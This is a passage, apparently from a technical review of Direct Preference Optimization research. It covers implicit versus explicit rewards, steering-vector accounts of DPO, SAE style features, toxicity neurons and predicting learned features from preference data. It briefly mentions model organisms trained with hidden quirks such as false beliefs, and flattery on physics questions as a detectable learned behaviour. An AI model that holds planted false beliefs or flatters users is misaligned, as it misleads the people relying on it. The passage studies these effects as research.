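| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model won every comparison on the original and reworded test pairs, and most on the translated pairs. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording.

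The size of the drops supports this less clearly. Rewording lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, so the gap between them hardly changed. Translation into French lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0. The implicit reward had less accuracy to lose, however, since it began only 14.6 points above chance. As a share of the accuracy above chance, rewording did hurt the implicit reward more, but translation into either language still hurt it less. Translation replaces nearly every word, so a scorer that depended only on particular tokens should have fallen close to 50 per cent. The implicit reward must also have been using something that survives translation, which could be as simple as length.

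Razin and colleagues give the same explanation for the gap on the original test pairs, since even ordinary test responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. If they are right, the gap should narrow as the training data covers more wordings. Two results fit this prediction. Lin and colleagues trained on far larger datasets and found near-equal accuracy on held-out pairs, and Shi and colleagues found that the explicit model's advantage grew as the number of pairs fell. But the Lin and Razin studies differ in more than the amount of data. Lin and colleagues chose their training settings by held-out accuracy, whereas Razin and colleagues trained until the models had almost perfectly fitted a small dataset.

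The largest gap in the table is for models trained on RewardMATH and tested on RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit model reached 98.8 per cent and the implicit reward 51.5 per cent. Razin and colleagues class this as a change of wording within one subject. But the RewardBench solutions are not rewordings of those in RewardMATH, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit model or better. With UltraFeedback training, it beat the explicit model by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code. With RewardMATH training, it was 14 points ahead on code, while neither kind of reward did better than chance on UltraFeedback. A general weakness in implicit rewards would not produce this pattern. Razin and colleagues had predicted only that the explicit model would lose its advantage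 in a new domain, and they do not explain why the implicit reward did better.

That lead may not hold generally either. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B as both an explicit and an implicit reward model and tested each on RewardBench. On reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, the explicit model scored 83.0 per cent and the implicit one 71.7 when trained on UltraFeedback. When they were trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit model led by 73.6 per cent to 62.0. Which reward carries over better to a new domain seems to depend on the training data as well as on how the model computes the reward.

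### Other differences between the two rewards

An explicit reward model scores the hidden representation of the complete response, while the implicit reward also uses representations of unfinished text, which could make it less accurate. It also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. They had one explicit model score the average of the representations at all positions in the response, and removed the reference model from one implicit reward. Neither change removed the gap.

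A third kind of reward model helps narrow down the cause. It is given the prompt and response, followed by a question about whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Training raises the probability of "Yes" after chosen responses and of "No" after rejected ones. This model uses the same output layer as DPO, but it scores a verdict on the response instead of the response's own tokens. With UltraFeedback training, it ranked 71.4 per cent of the original test pairs correctly, 66.7 per cent of the reworded ones, 66.0 per cent of the French ones and 67.2 per cent of the Spanish ones. A score based on token probabilities can therefore withstand rewording. This model also shared the explicit model's weakness on RewardBench mathematics, where it scored 49.7 per cent. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the other two models share a loss that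 this one does not use.

Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models score the two responses in a pair further apart, relative to the overall spread of their scores, than implicit ones do. On the UltraFeedback test pairs, the average distance was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards. Policy-gradient methods learn slowly when different responses get similar rewards, so an explicit model may be better for reinforcement learning even where both kinds of model rank responses equally well.

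### Whether having to generate explains the gap

Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of online training by arguing that checking a response is easier than writing one. This might also explain the gap in ranking accuracy. But Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can perfectly distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones even when the model can't write the correct ones.

Suppose every response is either correct or incorrect, and the implicit reward must score each correct response at least $\delta$ above each incorrect one. We can construct a policy that does this by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The implicit rewards of correct and incorrect responses then differ by exactly $\delta$, but the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$,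 which is 148 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. If the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy ranks every pair correctly but still writes a correct response less than once in six million attempts.

How much DPO has to learn about openings depends on how often they lead to a correct ending. In the earlier example, the two openings did so 90 and 10 per cent of the time, so DPO also had to learn which one to favour. If the rates are instead 1 and 3 in a million, multiplying the weight of the correct endings by 148 raises the average weight of the first opening to only 1.00015 and that of the second to 1.00044. The policy can then leave the openings almost unchanged and raise the probability of only the last tokens of a correct response. So when correct responses are extremely rare, the policy can score them with little of the planning it would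 need to write them.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but computer scientists believe no efficient method can find one in every network that has one. Each of the 1,000 training prompts described a network of ten points. The chosen response was an ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not.

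On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of the pairs correctly and the explicit reward model 98.0 per cent. Given one attempt per prompt, the DPO-trained model never wrote a correct cycle itself for either the training or the test networks. Every response in this task is an ordering of the same ten numbers, so the test responses contain no unfamiliar tokens. The wording explanation predicts that the implicit reward will do well when the vocabulary stays the same, as it did here, even though writing a cycle is much harder than checking one.

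The workshop paper *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to its learning a harder task, an explanation that Razin and colleagues reject. The paper presents evidence that writing high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad. It also finds that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective, and argues that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient.

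Both sides agree that writing a good response is harder than judging one. The Hamiltonian-cycle result shows only that this difficulty need not make an implicit reward rank responses badly. A lack of capacity cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of reward in the UltraFeedback experiments of Razin and colleagues, because both kinds fitted the training pairs, but it could matter with more data or smaller models. The argument about vocabularies is closer to Razin and colleagues' own explanation, since both attribute the problem to training on the probabilities of individual tokens.

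*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes removing the log-softmax from the implicit reward and reports that this makes the reward more effective. Removing it would not help separate "Sure" from "Nope" in the one-word example, because neither logit changes. It could matter for longer responses, where the softmax denominators come from different contexts and do not cancel.

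Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to ranking accuracy. They accept that Swamy and colleagues may be right about how the trained policies perform, and add reliance on wording as a second possible cause.

### Later evidence on implicit rewards

Several papers from 2026 are relevant to the argument, but none repeats the matched comparison. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO. This implicit reward ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 61.9 and 70.0. It was also the worst of the five at picking the best of several responses. The models were trained on different data, so the results cannot show how much of the gap comes from the type of reward.

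Some researchers now use implicit rewards to judge parts of a response. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes splitting the log-ratio into a reward for each token and using these rewards in reinforcement learning, although the training labels cover only complete responses. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) says that such token-level rewards can fit the training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. It attributes this to noise, because one label for the whole response has to determine every token's reward. This noise would weaken an implicit reward even if the wording of the responses never changed.

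An earlier study, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), compared DPO-trained versions of Mistral-7B with the reference model on UltraFeedback's validation set. The average log-probability changed little for most tokens in the vocabulary but a great deal for a small subset, which grew as the constraint keeping the model close to the reference weakened. A response's implicit reward can therefore depend heavily on whether it contains a few particular tokens. Some of those tokens may mark real differences in quality, so this alone does not make the reward superficial.

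A DPO policy can get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes experiments on HH-RLHF in which a DPO policy's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. In a GRPO run with a learned reward model, the reward and the win rate rose together. However, DPO had the higher win rate while both policies were still close to the reference model.

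Reliance on wording could produce this divergence, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, while the policy's own responses increasingly contain text that no pair covers. But the same divergence would appear if the pairs covered too few of the possible responses, and the experiment did not vary wording separately.

Preventing displacement can also make the implicit reward less accurate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tested several versions of DPO on UltraFeedback and on two datasets absent from training, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. The two versions that add a term to protect the chosen response's probability lost more ranking accuracy than the others. A developer's choice of version may therefore depend on whether they want the trained policy to score responses or only to generate them.

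## The case that DPO moves a model along a few directions

*D-STEER* (Raina and colleagues) argues that DPO works mainly by adding nearly the same vector to a model's activations whatever the prompt, and that subtracting this vector undoes the training. It concludes that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing what it believes. The mathematical argument is exact for a choice between two next tokens, but whether it holds for a model trained on thousands of long responses depends on further assumptions and on experiments.

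### The gradient for one next token

Razin and colleagues' explanation of displacement already used the fact that, for one-token responses, a DPO step moves the hidden state $h$ along the difference between the two token vectors. *D-STEER* builds on the same fact. Each token's logit is its vector's inner product with $h$, and the softmax denominator cancels because both tokens follow the same prompt:

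$$\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r) = \langle h, w_c\rangle - \langle h, w_r\rangle = \langle h, v\rangle, \qquad v = w_c - w_r$$

The reference model contributes only a constant to the margin, so the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$$

For a given pair of tokens, the prompt affects the length of this gradient, through the pair weight, but not its direction.

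### From one token to a dataset

Raina and colleagues treat $v$ as a direction that DPO reuses across prompts. *MetaSteer* rederives the identity and points out that it does not imply a common direction when the two tokens vary from pair to pair. A common direction emerges only if the differences $w_c - w_r$ have something in common.

The pairs' differences don't need to have much in common for their average to point mostly in a shared direction. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, with the shared part and all the individual parts at right angles to one another. A single difference then has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the shared direction. In the average over 100 pairs, the individual parts shrink to a combined length of 0.3, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.96. A modest regularity, such as chosen responses tending to open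 with a heading, could therefore dominate the summed gradient.

But the shared part can be zero. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the prompts in a dataset and "No" is the right answer to the other half, the two kinds of pair have exactly opposite differences, which average to zero. DPO can still learn this task, but only by making the model respond differently to different prompts, because adding one fixed vector to every hidden state would improve half of the answers and worsen the rest.

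Long responses raise a separate difficulty. As *MetaSteer* notes, the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two responses first diverge. After that, each response has its own hidden states and its own softmax denominators. The derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state at position $k$ is

$$w_{y_k} - \sum_i p_i w_i$$

which is the vector of the token at that position minus the average token vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. DPO pushes the chosen response's states along these vectors and the rejected response's states against them. The vectors change from word to word, so a long response behaves like a single token only if they too have a common component.

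Finally, training changes $h$ only through the parameters, so the shift in $h$ on another prompt depends on how the network processes that prompt. The gradient can point along $v$ while the actual shift points partly in other directions.

The derivation also gives no reason to expect DPO to be unusual in this respect. Supervised fine-tuning on a chosen token pushes $h$ along $w_c - \sum_i p_i w_i$, which is also a combination of token vectors. The argument is stronger for an explicit reward model, because at each step every pair pushes the chosen response's representation along the same learned vector $u$, however long the response is.

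### The measured shifts

Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two dialogue preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic HH. They ran the original and trained models on held-out prompts, took the difference between their final-layer hidden states for each prompt, and averaged these shifts to get a steering vector. The cosine similarity between an individual shift and this average was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

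They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors and gives each a singular value that measures its size. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. The pattern was strongest in layers 22 to 30, and they also report it for a smaller Mistral model.

These figures are high, but a large average shift can hide changes specific to each prompt. Suppose the hidden states for 100 prompts all move 3 units along a shared direction, and each also moves 1 unit along a direction that no other prompt uses. Each shift then has a cosine of 0.95 with the average. The first singular value is 30 and the others are all 1, so the ratio of the second to the first is 0.03. Both measures suggest a single direction, although every prompt has its own change a third as long as the shared one. Subtracting the average shift first leaves 99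 equal singular values, and no direction stands out.

Raina and colleagues describe the decomposition without that subtraction. Their figures allow a good deal of variation between prompts, since a cosine of 0.94 leaves 12 per cent of a shift's squared length outside the average direction. If the shifts are about equally long and the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first, this remainder must be spread over at least a dozen directions. It could still affect the model's answers, because a small change can decide between two tokens with similar logits.

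The choice of beta may also have made a simple result more likely. Raina and colleagues set it to 1, ten times the commonly used 0.1. At that value, a pair loses most of its weight after a much smaller change in the log-ratios, so training tends to move the model less.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the direction causes the change in behaviour, Raina and colleagues added multiples of it to the original model's hidden states. Up to a moderate multiple, alignment scores from a language-model judge improved and toxicity fell. At larger multiples, the text overlapped less with the reference answers and drifted from the prompt. They also subtracted multiples of the average shift from the trained model's hidden states. All the alignment measures got worse, and at a multiple of about 1 the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

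The two tests use different vectors under nearly the same symbol. In the addition test, Raina and colleagues define the vector as the difference between two token vectors. Adding $\lambda v$ to $h$ raises the logit gap between those tokens by $\lambda\|v\|^2$ in any model, with or without DPO training. An improvement therefore shows that the direction can produce preferred outputs, which is weaker than showing that the model learned to use it through DPO.

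The subtraction uses the average measured shift, which makes it a better test of what DPO did. But the output layer is fixed, so restoring the original hidden state restores the original output. If the shifts are nearly equal to their average, subtracting that average must bring back most of the old behaviour. Beyond this, the result shows that differences in the shift between prompts had little effect on the overall scores.

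### Is the shift specific to DPO?

*D-STEER* does not test a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, or an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, so its experiments cannot show whether a dominant average shift comes from DPO, from this data or from fine-tuning in general.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. The researchers gave models of about 1 billion parameters one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained some models with DPO and others with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations or on documents about the quirk, and matched the models on how often they showed the quirk. For each model, they then averaged the change in activations from training over 10,000 prompts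 and responses, added that average to the model's activations on unrelated prompts, and asked a language model to guess the quirk from the output.

The training method that made the quirk easiest to guess varied with the quirk and the base model. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into a large, general DPO dataset, it was usually harder to guess from the average shift than after almost any other kind of training. This is some evidence against treating an informative average shift as a signature of DPO. But the experiments don't measure how much of the total change lies along that shift. The quirks also appear only in particular contexts, whereas general preference training may affect nearly every answer.

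### Why some directions dominate early training

Im and Li (2024) give a clearer mechanism by which a few directions could dominate in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They use the Persona dataset, where the model should answer "Yes" to statements that fit a given character and "No" to those that don't. In their theory, only the output layer is trained, so the hidden states stay fixed.

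At the start of training, all pairs have the same weight. Each statement with the answer "Yes" adds its hidden state to the vector for "Yes", and each statement with the answer "No" subtracts its own. With equal numbers of both, the first update is proportional to $b = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Im and Li call the length of this difference the distinguishability of the behaviour. The first step is larger when the model already represents the two kinds of statement further apart.

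When the data mixes $m$ behaviours, the first update follows the average of their differences, $\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i b_i$, and improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\langle \bar b, b_i\rangle$. If two behaviours have differences (4, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (2, 0.5) and the improvements are in the ratio 8 to 0.5. The first behaviour's difference is four times as large, but the behaviour improves 16 times as much. If the second difference were (−1, 1), the average would be (1.5, 0.5) and the second inner product would be −1, so the update would make the second behaviour worse.

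Im and Li also prove that the total change in the output layer after $t$ steps is at most a constant times the product of $t$ and the distinguishability. The actual change could be far below this bound, so the evidence that more distinguishable behaviours are learned faster comes from their experiments. With Llama-2-7B, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable of five behaviours, subscribing to Buddhism, and slowest for the least distinguishable, subscribing to average utilitarianism. The order held when they trained all the parameters, and they found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B. When they trained two behaviours together, the model learned the one with the larger predicted improvement faster.

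The directions in this account differ from the one in *D-STEER*. The output layer learns to base its answer on where a statement's hidden state lies along $b$, and nothing adds $b$ to the activations. In the experiments that trained all the parameters, the hidden states for "Yes" and "No" statements moved further apart. Adding the same vector to every state would not have changed the distance between the two groups. A shift along one direction could separate them only if its size or sign depended on the statement. Raina and colleagues' final formula does allow the size to vary with the prompt, but allowing this means dropping part of the claim that the shift is the same everywhere.

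### Fixed vectors and adaptive steering

If DPO mainly adds one vector, a single well-chosen vector should lower the preference loss nearly as much as full training does. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested this with SimPO, a relative of DPO, using UltraFeedback and two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, needs no reference model, and adds a target for the margin.

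The fixed vector was the average difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses over 1,000 pairs, added at every position in layer 12. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the best version lowered the SimPO loss from 6.99 to 5.39. Training the whole model lowered it to 2.19. A small adapter that strengthens or weakens selected SAE features at each position, depending on the activations at layer 12, lowered it to 2.58. The fixed vector achieved 36 per cent of the adapter's improvement, even though both acted on the same layer.

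A different fixed vector might do better, because this one was an average and wasn't optimised for the loss. Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), for example, trains a single vector with a preference loss. Ferrao and colleagues argue that any single vector has too little capacity for a dataset as varied as UltraFeedback, but they didn't test a trained one. They found that a linear classifier at layer 12 could tell chosen from rejected responses only 54.75 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. So before training, no single direction in that layer separated the two well.

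*MetaSteer* suggests that whether DPO moves a model along a few directions depends on the behaviour. It uses the DPO loss to train low-rank adapters on a model's attention layers, with data covering many concepts at once. Each adapter's direct output is confined to a few directions, but attention combines those outputs differently in each context, so a low-rank change to the parameters does not have to produce a fixed shift in the activations. For 150 concepts and six models, *MetaSteer* compares the average shift with a vector computed from contrasting examples. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less for argument framing and how a discourse develops, which need different changes in different places. Low agreement rules out only that vector, since another fixed direction might fit better.

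### How much of the learned change is style?

Ferrao and colleagues' adapter makes it easier to explain what the model learned than a fixed vector does, because each of its outputs corresponds to an SAE feature with a written description. The adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter model. A language model used the descriptions to sort features into style features, such as punctuation, lists and code formatting, and alignment features, such as honesty, harm and refusal.

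Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss. The last column below gives the resulting increase in loss as a share of the adapter's total improvement from starting losses of 6.99 and 6.09.

| Model | Features switched off | SimPO loss | Share of improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 2.58 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Alignment | 2.63 | 1% |
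| Gemma-2-2B | Style | 5.12 | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Both | 5.45 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 2.46 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alignment | 2.67 | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Style | 3.21 | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Both | 4.10 | 45% |

More than half of the improvement in the smaller model depended on style features. In the larger model, about a fifth did, and more than half remained without either the style or the alignment features. Per feature, style mattered 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and 5.5 times as much in the larger. The classifier agreed only moderately with a human annotator, but the ratios were still about 22 and 3 under pessimistic assumptions about its errors.

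The larger model could also fit the preference data nearly as well without style features. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter with no access to those features, it reached a loss of 2.62, close to the original 2.46. The smaller model did worse, with a loss of 3.90. Style features therefore seem to be an easy way to satisfy the preference data, but only one of several ways for the larger model.

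The adapter also differs from ordinary preference training in that it badly damaged the model's text while reaching a low loss. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 76 per cent to zero. A published version of the same model with full SimPO training scored 78 per cent on GSM8K. The adapter and full training reached similar losses in different ways, so the features the adapter relied on may not be those that full training changes.

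### Toxicity: a few neurons or many small shifts?

Studies of how DPO makes a model less toxic examine whether the change is concentrated in a few parts of the model or spread across many. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, attributed the effect to a few toxic neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is, and some of these vectors promote insults and swear words. In their account, DPO leaves the vectors in place but makes the toxic neurons less active.

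In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation on four models. They trained a linear probe to find a direction that separates toxic from harmless comments, and picked the 256 neurons whose vectors aligned most closely with it. Then, in the model before DPO, they set only those neurons to their average activity after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If these neurons were responsible for DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does under DPO.

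The table shows the average toxicity score, from an automatic classifier, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

| Change to the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO training | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch the 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch every neuron that moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
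| Subtract the probe direction in the final layer | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Adjust 55% of neurons by 1% each | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The 256 neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The highest share was in GPT-2 Medium, which Yang and colleagues included for comparison with the earlier study. The rest came from small changes throughout the feed-forward layers. Changes to between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons reduced toxicity along the probe direction, and changes to the others increased it.

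Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. The groups cover every combination, so patching all four means patching about half the feed-forward neurons, selected because they moved in the direction that reduces toxicity. Given that selection, it is unsurprising that patching them sometimes reduces toxicity more than DPO does. The result still shows that many tiny changes can add up to the whole effect, which the explanation based on toxic neurons left out.

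These findings contradict the idea that DPO's effect is concentrated in a few neurons, but the effect could still be concentrated in a few directions. Thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to the same direction, and small coordinated changes can match or exceed DPO's reduction in toxicity, as the last row of the table shows. Yang and colleagues measured every neuron's contribution along the probe direction, so their main analysis could not have detected changes in other directions.

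Two of their other results are evidence against a single direction. Subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the final layer, at a strength chosen to preserve text quality, lowered toxicity less than DPO did in all four models. In GPT-2 Medium, they found three directions associated with different kinds of toxic words, and a neuron could reduce toxicity along one while increasing it along another. Toxicity may therefore occupy several directions even if one probe can detect most of it.

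*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also supports the view that DPO's changes are distributed. It found that DPO's changes were weaker and spread over more tokens and layers than those of a method designed to erase toxic representations. That method's changes were mainly in the deeper layers and on the toxic tokens.

### Behaviour and belief

*D-STEER* measured hidden states, judges' ratings of answers, toxicity and overlap with reference text. None of these measurements distinguishes a model that has changed its view from one that has only changed its answers. Researchers would have to check whether the trained attitude affects tasks that test it indirectly, or whether the model's internal representation of what is true or harmful has changed.

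Some of Raina and colleagues' evidence for shallowness follows from their design. They kept the token embeddings fixed during training, so the lack of change in those embeddings is not evidence about DPO. With a fixed output layer, every change in behaviour must also appear in the final hidden state, even if it originates much earlier in the network.

The number of directions a change involves is a poor measure of how deep the change is. If a model used one direction to represent whether a claim is true, moving the claim's representation along that direction could change both the model's answer and its later reasoning. A change spread over hundreds of directions might only affect how the model formats its answers.

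Im and Li provide more relevant evidence by testing how easily the training can be undone. They took models trained with DPO and trained them again with the labels reversed. The loss fell faster than when they trained the original model on the reversed labels, and on Anthropic's dialogue data the early steps undid most of the first round of training. This fits the view that behaviour learned through DPO is easy to reverse. Their explanation, however, is that the first round had moved the hidden states of the two kinds of statement further apart, which made either answer easier to learn. If so, DPO had changed how the model represents the statements, and the new representation made the behaviour easier to reverse.

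## The case that the preference data decides which features recur

After DPO, a model's text tends to contain more of the features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses in the training pairs. Bhalla and colleagues measured those features before training and used them to predict how a Llama model's text would change, with an R² of 0.9 for features found across the whole dataset. If the data determines which features change, a dominant direction in the activations may reflect regular differences between the paired responses more than the DPO loss. The study does not establish whether a few features account for most of the change. Bhalla and colleagues also found that removing the pairs that exhibit a behaviour does not always prevent it.

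### A reward made of concepts

In the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Bhalla and colleagues write this factor as a product over concepts. Let $c_i(x,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the score that a classifier for concept $i$ gives to a response. Then

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

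where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Both score 0.9 for correctness, but one scores 0.8 for bulleted lists and the other 0.4. With beta at 1, the best policy makes the bulleted response twice as likely as the other, although they are equally correct. With beta at 0.1 the factor is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If we subtract the list term from the reward, the two responses are equally likely again.

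A preference label does not record which of these terms mattered to the judge. If chosen responses are usually both more correct and more heavily formatted, both properties raise the reward. Bhalla and colleagues call the removal of an unwanted term "explaining away". They assume the concepts vary independently, which is often false. For example, bold text and bulleted lists tend to occur together, so a classifier for one partly detects the other. Subtracting the term for one therefore also removes some of the reward for the other.

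The formula starts from the RLHF objective, so it applies equally to a policy trained against an explicit reward model.

### Scoring a concept before training

Bhalla and colleagues worked with Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example responses, then ran an SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations for both responses in each pair.

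To counter feature splitting, Bhalla and colleagues first grouped the SAE's roughly 65,000 features. They measured how much knowing whether one feature is active helps to predict whether another is, and linked the 1 per cent of pairs with the strongest association. They then used an algorithm to find densely linked groups and dropped those with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters.

They also grouped the preference pairs into 512 data clusters, with a median size of 401 pairs. For each pair, they added up a cluster's activity over both responses, then put pairs with similar totals in the same data cluster. This step ignores which response was chosen, so a data cluster about dangerous requests can contain both pairs where a refusal was chosen and pairs where it was rejected. Grouping the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have built the result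 into the groups.

Only then did they compare the two sides. For a feature cluster $R$, let $a_g(y)$ be the share of a response's tokens on which feature $g$ is active. The score of one pair is

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\Big(\mathbb{1}[a_g(y_c) > 0.01] - \mathbb{1}[a_g(y_r) > 0.01]\Big)$$

Each feature contributes +1 if it passes the 1 per cent threshold only in the chosen response, −1 if it passes only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented cluster of four formatting features.

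| Feature | Chosen response | Rejected response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 4% | 2% | 0 |
| Heading | 2% | 0.5% | +1 |
| Bold text | 3% | 0% | +1 |
| Table | 0.2% | 0% | 0 |

The pair's score is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. If pairs about travel average 0.30 and all other pairs average 0.10, the effect specific to travel is 0.20. The baseline is the other pairs rather than zero because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would give many clusters a positive score regardless of topic. The researchers also discarded any effect whose sign differed between two halves of the data.

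A second version of the method finds groups of features that occur together in prompts, selects the prompts that express a group most strongly, and compares the chosen-minus-rejected difference on those prompts with the difference on other prompts. This can reveal a behaviour such as flattery on physics questions, which an average over all prompts would hide.

### How well the scores predict the change

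To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO, then sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the models before and after training to measure how much each cluster's activity had changed. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the observed changes for the response-wide clusters (R² = 0.9) and 58 per cent for the prompt-specific ones (R² = 0.58). The lower figure is unsurprising, since many prompt groups each make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or some 260 pairs.

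The higher figure is informative because the DPO loss does not guarantee it. The work on displacement showed that DPO can move probability to responses that appear in no pair. Here, the trained model's text did resemble the chosen responses in the features that distinguished them from the rejected ones.

A high R² does not show that the change was concentrated in a few features. If the observed changes in ten clusters match the predictions exactly, R² is 1 whether one cluster changes by 10 units and the other nine by 1 unit each, or the changes run evenly from 10 units down to 1. The largest change is 53 per cent of the total in the first case and 18 per cent in the second. Bhalla and colleagues do not report what share of the total change the largest clusters carried. Because R² is based on squared errors, a few clusters with very large changes could also produce a high value even if the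 predictions for the rest were poor.

The test covered one model and one dataset and did not vary the loss. The scores depend only on the preference pairs and the starting model, so they would predict the same features for any training method. The paper also leaves unclear which SAE produced the figures, because the main text describes one at layer 24 and an appendix describes one at layer 20 that was trained on different text.

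Goodfire, the researchers' company, has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, invites readers to sign up for Silico, a platform into which the company is building the method. The announcement promises predictions of what "RL will amplify or suppress", but the experiments used only DPO, and Goodfire lists online training among its future plans. The announcement also argues that a language model reading the data would have to guess what another model will learn, whereas an SAE allows direct measurement. Neither the announcement nor the paper compares the two approaches.

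### Interventions on the learning signal

The data and the trained model would also correlate if both reflected something else, such as habits the model already had. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used four kinds of intervention to change the learning signal for particular concepts, then trained again.

*Filtering* removes pairs, or single tokens, in which the concept seems to account for the preference. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training does less to make it a general habit. Developers then leave the instruction out when they use the model. *Activation steering* has a similar effect, but adds a direction to the model's activations during training instead of an instruction.

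*Reward shaping* changes the loss itself. If $s(y)$ measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and $m$ is the usual margin, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

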